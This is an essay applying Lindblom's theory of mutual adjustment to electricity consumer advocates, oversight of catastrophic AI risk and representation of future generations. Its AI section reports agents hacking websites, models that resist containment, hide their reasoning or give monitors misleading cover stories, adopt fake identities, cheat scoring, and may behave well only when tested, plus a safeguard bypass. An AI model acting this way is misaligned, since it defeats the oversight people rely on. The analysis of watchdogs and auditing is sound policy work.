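Lindblom maintained, with some justification, that his early and late views were consistent. He had warned in 1959 that not every watchdog is powerful enough, and in 1961 he had acknowledged gross disparities of influence. His early examples were mostly ordinary decisions, such as road budgets. And the comparative claim can still hold even if mutual adjustment works badly, provided that central decision is worse.

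But Social Science Works points out that in the 1960s Lindblom, like many pluralists, seemed to assume that no group had an extraordinarily strong bargaining position, and that if one gained such a position, a counterforce would generally arise. He later rejected this view outright.

Lindblom's 1959 and 1979 statements conflict most clearly on the distribution of income. In 1959 it was his example of how well mutual adjustment works. By 1979 he counted the distribution of income and wealth among the grand issues on which pluralism was almost invisible. He could have said that groups bargain over pieces of the distribution, such as farm prices and school budgets, while nobody contests the whole. That would make the two statements compatible, but the example would no longer support his 1959 claim, because the distribution as a whole would have no watchdog. In 1976 Dahl and Lindblom had observed,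 in a passage Manley quotes, that the distribution remained "pretty much where it was" in 1953.

Manley's broader complaint was that the two men now wanted major structural reforms but still expected to get them by small steps through the existing institutions. They had even recommended incremental change as a way of "smuggling" reform into society. Manley found this contradictory, but it isn't logically so, because small changes can add up to a large one. The difficulty is that somebody has to keep pressing for the next small change in the distribution of wealth, and Lindblom had said that hardly anyone was pressing on that issue.

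In 2000, an interviewer for the Dutch academic magazine Facta asked Lindblom whether he had grown more radical. He said that he had "become more inclined to the left" and more willing to reform the market, according to the account Social Science Works later published. But the idea of a convention to write a new American constitution horrified him because of the people who would take part. He had kept his distrust of grand designs, and with it the comparative claim. The factual claim that almost every interest has a watchdog holds only if it leaves out some of the largest interests people have.

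### What a central body would need

A central body trying to identify more interests than mutual adjustment reveals would have one real advantage, since it could go looking for them. A census counts people who never write to an agency, and a health survey might find the families who drink from a contaminated well before they suspect the water. Mutual adjustment depends on somebody turning up. Education Evolving's *Resisting Comprehensive Action* uses people on a busy pavement to illustrate coordination without a centre. They get past one another without direction because everyone at risk of a collision is there and can see it coming.

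The central body would also need enough staff to make sense of the interests it found. Staff time can quickly run short. In 1984, the EPA had a month of one employee's time for each new chemical. The body would probably assign different staff to different interests, and would then have its own watchdogs, with a superior who could overrule them. It would also need a reason to act on what it knew. The Atomic Energy Commission was well placed to study the fallout from its weapons tests, but it also wanted to continue the tests.

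Lindblom's comparative reply is strongest on the grand issues. A central government depends on private investment as much as a collection of separate agencies does, so giving it more of the decisions would not end the privileged position of business. Having the government take over the investment as well might end it. But Lindblom had studied the communist governments that did this, and he thought they ignored their subjects' preferences because they believed they already had the correct theory.

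Later research has mostly supported Lindblom's low opinion of central analysis. Bendor concluded that the evidence for this part of the theory, about both the limits of human thought and the effects of conflicting preferences, had grown stronger since 1959. He found less support for incrementalism itself, which had almost disappeared as a complete strategy, though its separate techniques were thriving in many fields, often alongside the kind of optimisation that Lindblom associated with the root method. If practitioners combine the two methods successfully, comparing pure versions of them is of little help in deciding what a government should do.

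Edward Woodhouse, who had written the study of hazardous technologies with Morone, and Andrew Weiss defended incrementalism in 1992 against four persistent criticisms: that it lacks goals, is conservative, suits only a limited range of problems, and is hostile to analysis. Critics who call it conservative, for example, confuse the size of each change with the speed and direction of change over time. A city that increases its spending on buses by 5% a year will double it in about fourteen years. Lindblom had argued in 1979 that a quick series of small changes can transform policy sooner than an occasional big one, partly because small changes provoke less opposition.

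This defence works well against the claim that small steps must preserve the status quo. But it doesn't help people who lack a watchdog, since a government can take quick small steps in a direction that harms them. Weiss and Woodhouse also complained that policy scholars had never made a sustained attempt to explain how practitioners could become better incrementalists. The same complaint applies to the argument over watchdogs, because both sides had asked whether mutual adjustment beats central decision, when a legislature could instead try to improve the mutual adjustment it already has.

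### A watchdog created by law

Mutual adjustment might work better if a neglected interest had a defender with legal powers and public money. Lindblom's contrast between mutual adjustment and central decision leaves this option out, though his wider theory allows it. According to Social Science Works, he held that government should regulate the bargaining itself. On this view, if negotiations over livestock farming gave too little protection to animals and the environment, government should strengthen the groups that spoke for them.

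American states did something like this for people who buy electricity. A state commission decides what a private utility may charge, mainly in a proceeding called a rate case. The utility presents its costs and usually asks to charge more. The commission decides which costs customers must cover, how much profit shareholders may earn, and how to divide the bill among households, shops and factories.

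Households were in the position that Olson described. Each had a few dollars at stake, and the proceedings required lawyers and accountants. The National Council on Electricity Policy's *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates* explains that individual customers could not realistically take part, although the decisions affected them greatly. According to Holburn and Vanden Bergh's *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* (2006), commissions could also refuse to admit consumer representatives, who therefore spent part of their money arguing for the right to participate.

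Then fuel prices rose, and by 1980 electric utilities were asking for about $11 billion in rate increases, more than ten times as much as in 1970. Holburn and Vanden Bergh count 31 states that created independent consumer advocates between 1970 and 1995 and gave them funding and a guaranteed right to take part.

Holburn and Vanden Bergh wanted to know why some states created an advocate and others did not. Rising fuel costs mattered, but politics mattered more. Governments controlled by Democrats were more likely to create an advocate, especially if they were unsure of winning the next election. A party that expects to lose power can't count on being able to press the commission itself later, so it has more reason to set up an office that will keep arguing for consumers and resist being abolished. This pattern was particularly strong for advocates that represented only households, and it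 did not appear for those that represented industrial customers, who were already well organised.

So the households got their watchdog from a central decision, made partly for partisan reasons. They were lucky to have votes and a monthly bill that showed exactly what they were losing. No state appears to have abolished its advocate, though five still have none, according to the National Council on Electricity Policy.

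### What happens in a rate case

A consumer advocate receives all the evidence that the utility files, and can hire experts, present its own witnesses and appeal to the courts. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013) report in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy in the electric utility sector* that the average office had a budget of $1 million to $2 million in 2009 and a staff of ten to fifteen. The advocate has no vote on the commission, but the commission has to base its decision on the evidence, and a court may overturn a decision that ignores the advocate's case without good reason. The law thus gives the advocate some of the influence that an ordinary lobby would have to get from money or votes.

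In 2006 Commonwealth Edison, an Illinois utility, asked for an increase of $337 million a year. Its request assumed that shareholders would earn a yearly profit of 11% on the money they had invested, known as the return on equity. The Citizens Utility Board, a consumer advocate, hired an expert who used a different method of valuation and argued for a substantially lower figure. The commission's staff recommended 10.19%. The commission praised the advocate's approach but did not adopt its exact recommendation, and set the return at 10.045%.

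Most of that reduction matched what the staff had already proposed, so the advocate's visible contribution was at most the last 0.145 percentage points. A single case can't show what would have happened without the advocate. Fremeth and colleagues therefore studied 1,349 rate cases involving 186 utilities between 1980 and 2007, in states with and without advocates. They allowed for interest rates, fuel prices, party control and fixed differences between states.

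Fremeth and colleagues found that commissions allowed a return on equity about 0.45 percentage points lower where there was an advocate. For an average utility with $1.75 billion of equity, this came to $7.9 million a year, several times the budget of a typical advocate's office, but only about $6 a year per household. A utility in a state with an advocate was also 14 percentage points less likely to have a rate case in any given year. They think utilities put off their requests because they expected opposition. If so, advocates also protected consumers by discouraging rate cases.

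The largest effect was on how commissions divided costs among customers. Households in states with an advocate paid about $42 a year less than they otherwise would have, and industrial and commercial customers paid more. That estimate is shaky because it depends on three states that created advocates between 1990 and 2007. If it is right, the advocates mostly moved costs from households to businesses, although the law usually requires them to represent all customers. It is then unclear who was protecting the interests of businesses.

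States that create advocates may also be friendlier to consumers in other ways. To account for this, Fremeth and colleagues used a second method that relied on whether a state had an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against the government. They chose ombudsmen because states that have them probably favour consumers more. This method gave an even larger reduction in returns, 0.83 points. But a state's pro-consumer attitude could also influence a commission directly, so this estimate deserves less trust than the smaller one.

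Even with these doubts, the study offers something close to the comparison that Lindblom never made. In states without an advocate, the main protector of consumers is the commission, which is supposed to weigh everybody's interests together. Households seem to do better when an advocate whose main job is to defend them argues before that same commission, as Lindblom would have expected. The finding doesn't prove that prices are fairer, since there is no agreed formula for dividing costs between a household and a factory. Lower profits could also discourage investment that customers will want later, and the study did not measure the reliability of supply.

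What an advocate can achieve depends a lot on the rules around it. Fremeth and colleagues note that advocates in Britain have substantial resources but may achieve less because regulators have less of an obligation to answer their evidence. In Ontario, after large industrial and commercial customers had come to dominate the representation of consumers, a new law required the energy regulator to set up a process for representing consumers in its own proceedings, as Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* (2016) explains. A regulator in that position has to arrange criticism of its own decisions, and it may not want that criticism to be very effective.

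Opponents can adapt as well. Fremeth, Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2016), in *Corporate Political Strategy in Contested Regulatory Environments*, argue that firms facing more opposition in hearings invest more in building support. Katz and Schneider (2023) found that advocates now also consider work outside the rate case essential, including working groups, legislative hearings and press conferences. An office of a dozen people can't attend everything, and a utility with a larger staff may prefer the meetings that the advocate misses.

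Electricity is a favourable case for a watchdog of this kind. A utility can't move its customers to another state, so it has less of the power that made German politicians compete for Tesla. The commission makes similar decisions repeatedly, and can usually correct a mistake from one rate case in the next. The legislature could also see whom it was trying to help. A law can give money, access and some influence to people whose interest is already recognised. Several countries have tried this for people not yet born by appointing commissioners for future generations. Such a law can't help an interest that no legislator has noticed, or that most legislators would rather leave undefended.

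## Who watches over catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, either through misuse or because of how the system itself behaves. People get no regular signal of this risk comparable to a household's electricity bill. Nobody could repair the damage afterwards, so a watchdog that arrived as late as Lindblom's churchmen would be useless. It has to prevent the catastrophe, either by foreseeing it or by learning enough from smaller accidents.

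Smaller accidents have already happened. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, describes another incident from May, in which OpenAI's agents hacked a German website and turned it into a message board for each other. Lindblom expected a society to learn from early, correctable failures like these.

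### A crowd of new watchdogs

Olson's theory predicts few defenders for an interest like this one, because everybody would benefit from safer AI whether or not they had paid for it, while a handful of companies would bear most of the cost. Yet defenders have multiplied. Hardly any of the bodies that now specialise in AI risk existed when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Britain set up a government institute to test advanced AI in 2023, and the United States and the European Union soon created bodies of their own. METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures what AI models can do by themselves, became independent in 2023.

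Advocacy groups have grown too. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other organisations asked the Senate for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. Some signatories, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, work mainly on the dangers of AI. Others, such as Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, have taken up the issue alongside their main concerns.

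The public is also uneasy. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. The question was only about speed, and people may have been thinking more of jobs or schools than of mass death. Still, Truman would have expected this unease from a potential group, and politicians seem to have noticed it. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that by mid-September Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing their leaders for a vote on an AI bill.

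So Lindblom's claim passes its first test more easily here than it did for people living near boat factories. But the bodies differ greatly in what they can do.

| Watchdog | What it can compel | Size | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety staff | Only what their employer allows | Varies by company | The best of anyone |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Nothing | $10 million a year | By agreement with companies |
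| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | About $80 million a year | By agreement with companies |
| EU AI Office | Information, access to models, recalls, fines | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Can demand it for models on the EU market |
| METR | Nothing | A few dozen staff | By agreement, often for a few weeks |
| Advocacy groups | Nothing | Mostly small | None |
| Congress | Testimony and documents; can pass laws | Large, with few AI specialists | None as a matter of course |
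| State attorneys general | Documents, through investigations and lawsuits | Large offices with many other duties | None as a matter of course |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents and testimony; orders to protect consumers | Over 1,000 staff for the whole economy | None as a matter of course |

The people who know most about the models can compel almost nothing, and most of those with legal powers don't have access to the models. The European office is the main exception, at least formally.

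### Who pays them, and who pushes back

Like the citizen groups in Walker's survey, AI safety groups depend on patrons. The field's largest donor is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Its main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. These ties haven't obviously silenced anyone, since the institute has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence that would affect Anthropic as much as its rivals. But groups that share a few donors may also share blind spots, and they could all lose their funding at once. The older consumer organisations on the September letter matter for this reason, even though they don't specialise in AI.

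The companies have more money to spend on politics. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and Anthropic $720,000, while Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying on all subjects. Much more money goes into elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favours light regulation of AI, raised about $125 million in 2025, enough to fund the American government's AI testing centre for more than twelve years. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both made large gifts. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards.

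It is hard to tell what this money bought. A committee can improve its record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway, and Baumgartner and colleagues found that the richer side had only a modest advantage in lobbying disputes that many people were following, as many now follow AI. Both sides evidently think the money matters, because *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) predicts that spending on AI in the 2028 elections will far exceed what committees spent in 2026.

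A company that funds a watchdog may also want a say in what the watchdog asks for. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 2026) called for strong regulation that would apply equally to all the leading developers. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than a bipartisan bill already under discussion and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than under existing law. This is one critic's reading of a discussion draft, though other safety advocates also attacked the draft. Anthropic is both an ally of people who want regulation and a company that regulation would restrain, and outsiders cannot be sure which role will shape its position in a given negotiation.

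Opponents can also make a watchdog's work harder. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofit critics, including Encode, which had campaigned for a Californian AI safety law and later signed the letter to the Senate. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, was suing to stop the company's conversion into a more ordinary profit-making company. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena demanding his private messages with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. He denied that Musk had funded Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

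Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had intervened in the case on Musk's side and that it was reasonable to ask who was paying for this. He added that deputies often deliver such papers. Joshua Achiam, who led the company's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

Kwon's question about funding was fair, but it is less clear why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill to answer it. Whatever OpenAI intended, a nonprofit with a handful of staff has to pay a lawyer to respond to a subpoena, and other small groups have probably become warier of criticising the company.

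### What the watchdogs can see

AI company employees are the best-informed watchdogs. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, and that these models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, and others thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. People who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues, but many employees have still noticed a threat.

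Researchers have also noticed that they are losing some of their ability to watch AI models. They used to rely on models that wrote out their reasoning step by step, so that a monitor could catch a dangerous plan before the model carried it out. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models now write out less of their reasoning, and some hide it entirely or write a misleading "cover story" for human readers.

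Even a company may learn late about what its own models have done. Citing Reuters, Irwin reports that the German website incident took place in May and that OpenAI officials had learned of it "weeks" before Reuters revealed it on 4 September. The company had kept quiet until then. If this is right, other bodies could not learn from the accident until journalists found out about it. The press rarely appears on lists of AI watchdogs, but in this case it revealed an incident that several official watchdogs could not.

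The American government's testers are poorly equipped to find such things themselves. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI, a small, recently renamed division of the Commerce Department, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of the parent agency has also served as acting director.

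The centre has also stopped publishing its research. In August members of Congress began to ask why it no longer released reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. Two former officials said that by November its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees would soften its findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention.

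As a result, the public now depends on AI companies to learn what the government's testers think of them. Anthropic announced in June that CAISI researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That may well be true, but CAISI isn't issuing any reports that readers could use to check it.

Money is the easier problem to fix. Even OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more. In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called this sum insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million. He then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need.

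The UK AI Security Institute is richer and still publishes. One of its reports, which Irwin mentions, described an Anthropic model that had taken on "multiple fake identities". But the institute has no legal right to test anything. American companies give it access voluntarily, and the US government may have a say in whether they continue. Since August the US administration has had an unpublished framework for testing advanced models. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

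METR also works by invitation. In April 2025 it had about three weeks to test o3, a model that OpenAI was preparing to release. It published its finding that the model tried to cheat the scoring system in between 1% and 2% of its attempts. It warned that it might have underestimated what the model could do, because it had worked quickly and with simple methods. METR can at least be frank about such limits, since the companies don't pay it for its evaluations.

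The work has become harder since then. METR reported in November 2026 that AI's abilities in software and research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A good test needs tasks that the best models still fail, and skilled people to attempt the same tasks for comparison. Models now sometimes complete tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day, so each new test takes more work to build and check.

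These testers all depend on the companies for access and mostly observe models in tests, so they are less independent of one another than they may look. If a model behaves well whenever it can tell it is being tested, the staff, METR and both governments will tend to miss the same problem. A fifth tester of the same kind would add little, by the earlier arithmetic of shared blind spots. An incident outside testing, such as the one on the German website, is a separate source of information, which is one reason prompt disclosure matters so much.

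### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

The newest watchdogs don't exist yet. On 29 September 2026 six AI companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that they have since agreed to deadlines. By 31 December each must hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

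The auditors have no deadline. Each company picks its own auditor and, apparently, writes the standards its controls must meet. According to ABC News, the administration has not said how it will check that the companies carry out the accord.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the choice of auditor can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, compared this system with one in which auditors were assigned to factories at random, received a fixed fee from a common fund, and had their measurements checked occasionally. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the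 factories reduced their pollution.

A firm that audits OpenAI will have the same incentive as one that audits a dye works in Gujarat, although it will have a more public reputation to protect and a harder job, since measuring smoke is simpler than judging whether a model might escape its developers' control. The White House could fix the incentive at little expense by keeping the accord and assigning the auditors itself.

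### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The best evidence that somebody can stop a dangerous model comes from June 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with strong safeguards against misuse, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to both. Anthropic suspended both models for all users that day and restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

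Researchers at Amazon, a cloud company that has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government learned of their report and acted within three days of the release. This fits Lindblom's claim about watchdogs well, because one organisation noticed a danger and another quickly dealt with it, using its power to overrule one of the most important companies in the industry.

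Whether this protected anyone from a catastrophe depends on what the government was trying to prevent. Its letter to Anthropic cited national security, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Administration officials believed the bypass unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. A senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" and said it had not taken requests to fix the problem seriously. A source close to Anthropic denied this, saying that in the first call the caller gave no details and only asked the company to pull the model within 90 minutes.

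Anthropic's description of the danger is also far milder. The bypass led Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic reported that weaker models already available could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. The company had an obvious interest in making the problem look small, and the government has not published its evidence.

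A severe cyberattack, on a power grid for example, could kill many people, so the order had at least some bearing on catastrophic misuse. But it barred only foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic withdrew them from Americans as well because it could not check users' nationalities in time. If it had been able to, American criminals could still have used the models, and the order would have done nothing about a model that misbehaved on its own. The episode shows that the government can stop a release, but it is only weak evidence that the government will stop the most dangerous ones.

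The order probably had a larger effect on companies it did not apply to. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wide release. Lindblom would have called this deferential adjustment. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes much the same thing.

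This is as close as the United States has come to central decision about AI, so it can be compared with mutual adjustment. The central body clearly had the weight that other watchdogs lacked, but its knowledge was less impressive. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico, in remarks quoted by PYMNTS, that the government had not hired the experts such work requires and was relying on an "almost vibes-based system". Lindblom predicted that a central body would struggle to notice things, but this one, with a $10 million testing centre, has made little effort to do so.

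A central body can also have other aims, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. The Center for American Progress points out that the administration had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, and that a secret system would let a president hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. There is no evidence that this happened in June. But this White House has repeatedly said it wants America to lead the world in AI, which could make it reluctant to hold back any American model. In October it put the director of national intelligence in charge of a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

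The legal basis is uncertain too. Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department, called the controls unprecedented in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). A writer in Just Security argued that courts would quickly block any compulsory approval system that lacked a plausible basis in statute. A company with more to lose from delay than from a lawsuit might test that argument in court.

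### What the others can stop

Safety staff inside a company can object or resign, but they usually can't halt a project. OpenAI's board had more formal power but failed to use it successfully. In November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The episode showed that legal authority over a company may have little effect if the staff and investors would rather follow someone else. It wasn't a direct test of safety oversight, because the dispute was not about a particular dangerous model.

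The staff still have some influence. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work. Some of the employees Mills describes fear that executives will put profits first when a delay becomes very expensive.

State attorneys general gained stronger influence, more or less by accident, because OpenAI began as a charity. The attorneys general of Delaware and California have the power to protect charitable assets, so they could set conditions when OpenAI wanted to restructure in 2025. One condition was that a safety committee of the controlling nonprofit must be able to halt the release of a model, even one that met the company's own risk thresholds. This is probably the most direct protection against catastrophe that any American official has obtained from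 an AI company. It doesn't extend to Google or Meta, which were never charities, and the committee's members still sit on OpenAI's nonprofit board.

Other legal actions mostly concern consumers. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had misrepresented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. That month the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, and it reportedly sought documents on safety incidents. Those documents might be very useful to others who watch the industry. But a company that truthfully warned customers that its product might end civilisation would not have deceived them. The threat of court-awarded damages can also make companies more careful, but it is weakest for disasters that would leave nobody able to pay or to sue.

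The EU AI Office has the best legal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information about the most powerful general-purpose models, test them, order a company to withdraw one from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. These powers are too new to have much of a record. A company could also keep a model out of Europe, and it is unclear how far the law applies to a model that a company in California uses only internally.

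That gap matters everywhere, because most of these controls apply when a company releases a model. Mills says that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, and that staff at both companies have discussed keeping the strongest models for internal use. Blocking a release would then leave the model running inside the company that built it, where it might help design its successor. Anthropic likewise told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

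Legislators could close the gap. California's governor vetoed an ambitious safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but a year later he signed a milder one that requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Congress has been slower. House committees approved eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

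Even so, the proposals have become tougher. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. By December, Hashim and colleagues report, Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Advocacy groups had asked in their September letter for state laws to be protected. They can't claim sole credit for the change, given the summer's incidents, but it fits Lindblom's picture of pressure that builds until officials respond.

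The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal standards. Both would leave the testing to independent organisations, so much would depend on who chose and paid the testers. The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would also allow CAISI to limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and to require human oversight of AI research. The bill would greatly expand the responsibilities of the centre, which currently has no permanent director.

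In Lindblom's terms, these bills would use a central decision to strengthen watchdogs, much as state legislatures did for people who buy electricity. The difficulty is that the bills would take time to pass and come into force. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with support from both parties, and it has only one Republican backer. If it passed, the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into force. METR estimates that the length of the tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the length would double five times before the evaluators started work, and they would face models that could handle tasks about 32 times as long as today's.

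## Who speaks for future people

In 1961 Lindblom wrote that mutual adjustment lets any value influence policy if some group of people thinks it important. People not yet born cannot think a value important, form a group, write to an agency or sue, so any protection they get must come from a proxy, someone alive now who speaks for them.

Suppose a town has to dispose of toxic waste from an old dye works. It can bury the waste in steel drums for $1 million or build a concrete vault for $10 million. The drums will start to leak in about eighty years, and the leak will cost the town $500 million in illness and ruined groundwater. The vault is worth the extra $9 million even to an investor who wants a return of 4% a year, because avoiding a $500 million loss in eighty years is worth about $22 million today. But nearly everyone who would pay for the vault will be dead by the time the drums would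 have leaked.

### Colm's question

Gerhard Colm asked how unborn generations could express their preferences as part of his larger complaint that Lindblom had left out the general interest. Colm observed that someone buying a refrigerator does not tell the dealer that a lower price would serve economic growth. But a citizen in the defence business who wants more defence spending has to argue that the country needs it, because pointing out his own stake will not get him far. Colm also mentioned people who vote to borrow money for schools although they have no children there, and he doubted that they were as odd as economic theory made them look.

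Unlike a sum of partisan interests, a general interest can include the unborn directly. But somebody still has to define it and decide how much the people of the next century count in it. Colm admitted that everyone's idea of the general interest reflects their own position in society. His alternative therefore also needs proxies for future people, and differs from mutual adjustment mainly in what they argue about.

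He also anticipated the easiest reply, that concern for others is just one more thing partisans want. He thought this was logically sound but hid an important distinction. The reply still works quite well for Lindblom's purposes, because a value needs only someone alive to hold it. If a conservation society in the town cares about the residents of the next century, it can bargain for the vault. Könczöl (2013), in *Future Generations and Deliberative Democracy*, argues similarly that future persons have no actual rights or interests to represent, but that they matter to people now and institutions can build on that psychological fact.

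Lindblom's framework cannot ensure that future people's interests get the right weight. He expected bargaining to work well when the active groups roughly represent the citizens who are not indifferent. The unborn are not among those citizens, so even perfect representation gives them only as much weight as the living choose to. If the town's residents would together pay $2 million to spare their successors, bargaining that faithfully reflects their preferences leads to the drums. The unborn also have no leverage, since they cannot retaliate against an official or withdraw their consent to democracy.

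Lindblom's reliance on redress is more convincing. Future people will be partisans too, and they can repeal a bad pension law or move a road. Most of what governments do is probably reversible, at some cost. But once the waste has spread through the groundwater, future people cannot remove all of it. Lindblom did recognize that policy analysts routinely neglect effects this distant, such as the extremely long-run consequences for family life of farm policies that push people into cities, but he did not say who would take them up.

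### Whether the living will do

Many people and institutions look out for future people. Parents want a decent world for their children, and a twenty-year-old who may live into the 2080s has a selfish reason to care about that decade. Many churches teach that people hold the earth in trust. Some conservation groups can protect things without political influence. The National Trust, a British charity, has been able since 1907 to declare land inalienable, which means it can never sell that land. Budget offices look ahead too, and the trustees of the American Social Security system publish 75-year projections.

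Since generations overlap, each could look after the next two and leave the rest to them. This chain would work well for a forest, because every generation can see whether the trees are still standing, but it would fail for the drums, because each generation would test the water and find it clean for eighty years. Thompson (2010) adds in *Representing Future Generations* that ties to later people grow weaker and vaguer the further away they are in time, while many policies now have their largest effects a century or more ahead.

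Even a well-informed proxy may have no influence. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, has warned about long-term federal debt for decades. Yet debt held by the public rose from about 35% of national income in 2007 to about 100% in 2025. A financial crisis and a pandemic explain much of the increase, and future taxpayers benefited from some of the spending, but the warnings evidently did little to slow it.

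Thompson calls democracy's bias towards the present "presentism" and traces it to several causes. People want good things soon. Officials hold power for a few years and want results within that time. Older voters are numerous and obtain benefits that younger people have to pay for. Finally, a theory that builds policy out of the demands of existing citizens, as interest group pluralism does, is bound to favour the present, and this cause applies directly to Lindblom. The philosophers Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren made a similar complaint in 1983, writing that representatives "naturally focus their attention" on the people who can vote them in or out (quoted in Rose 2024, *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*).

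Thompson acknowledges that presentism has a good side, since democracies are less inclined than other governments to sacrifice a living generation for a distant goal. Governments that don't have to worry about voters have often treated the future badly too. From the 1960s, Soviet planners irrigated cotton with water from the rivers that fed the Aral Sea, and most of the sea dried up. A central decision can also work very well for future people. Norway's parliament set up a fund for the country's oil revenue in 1990 and, under a later budget guideline, governments aim to spend only its expected return. The fund is now worth well over $1.5 trillion. But Norway is a democracy with an unusual windfall, so it was easier for its voters to be generous.

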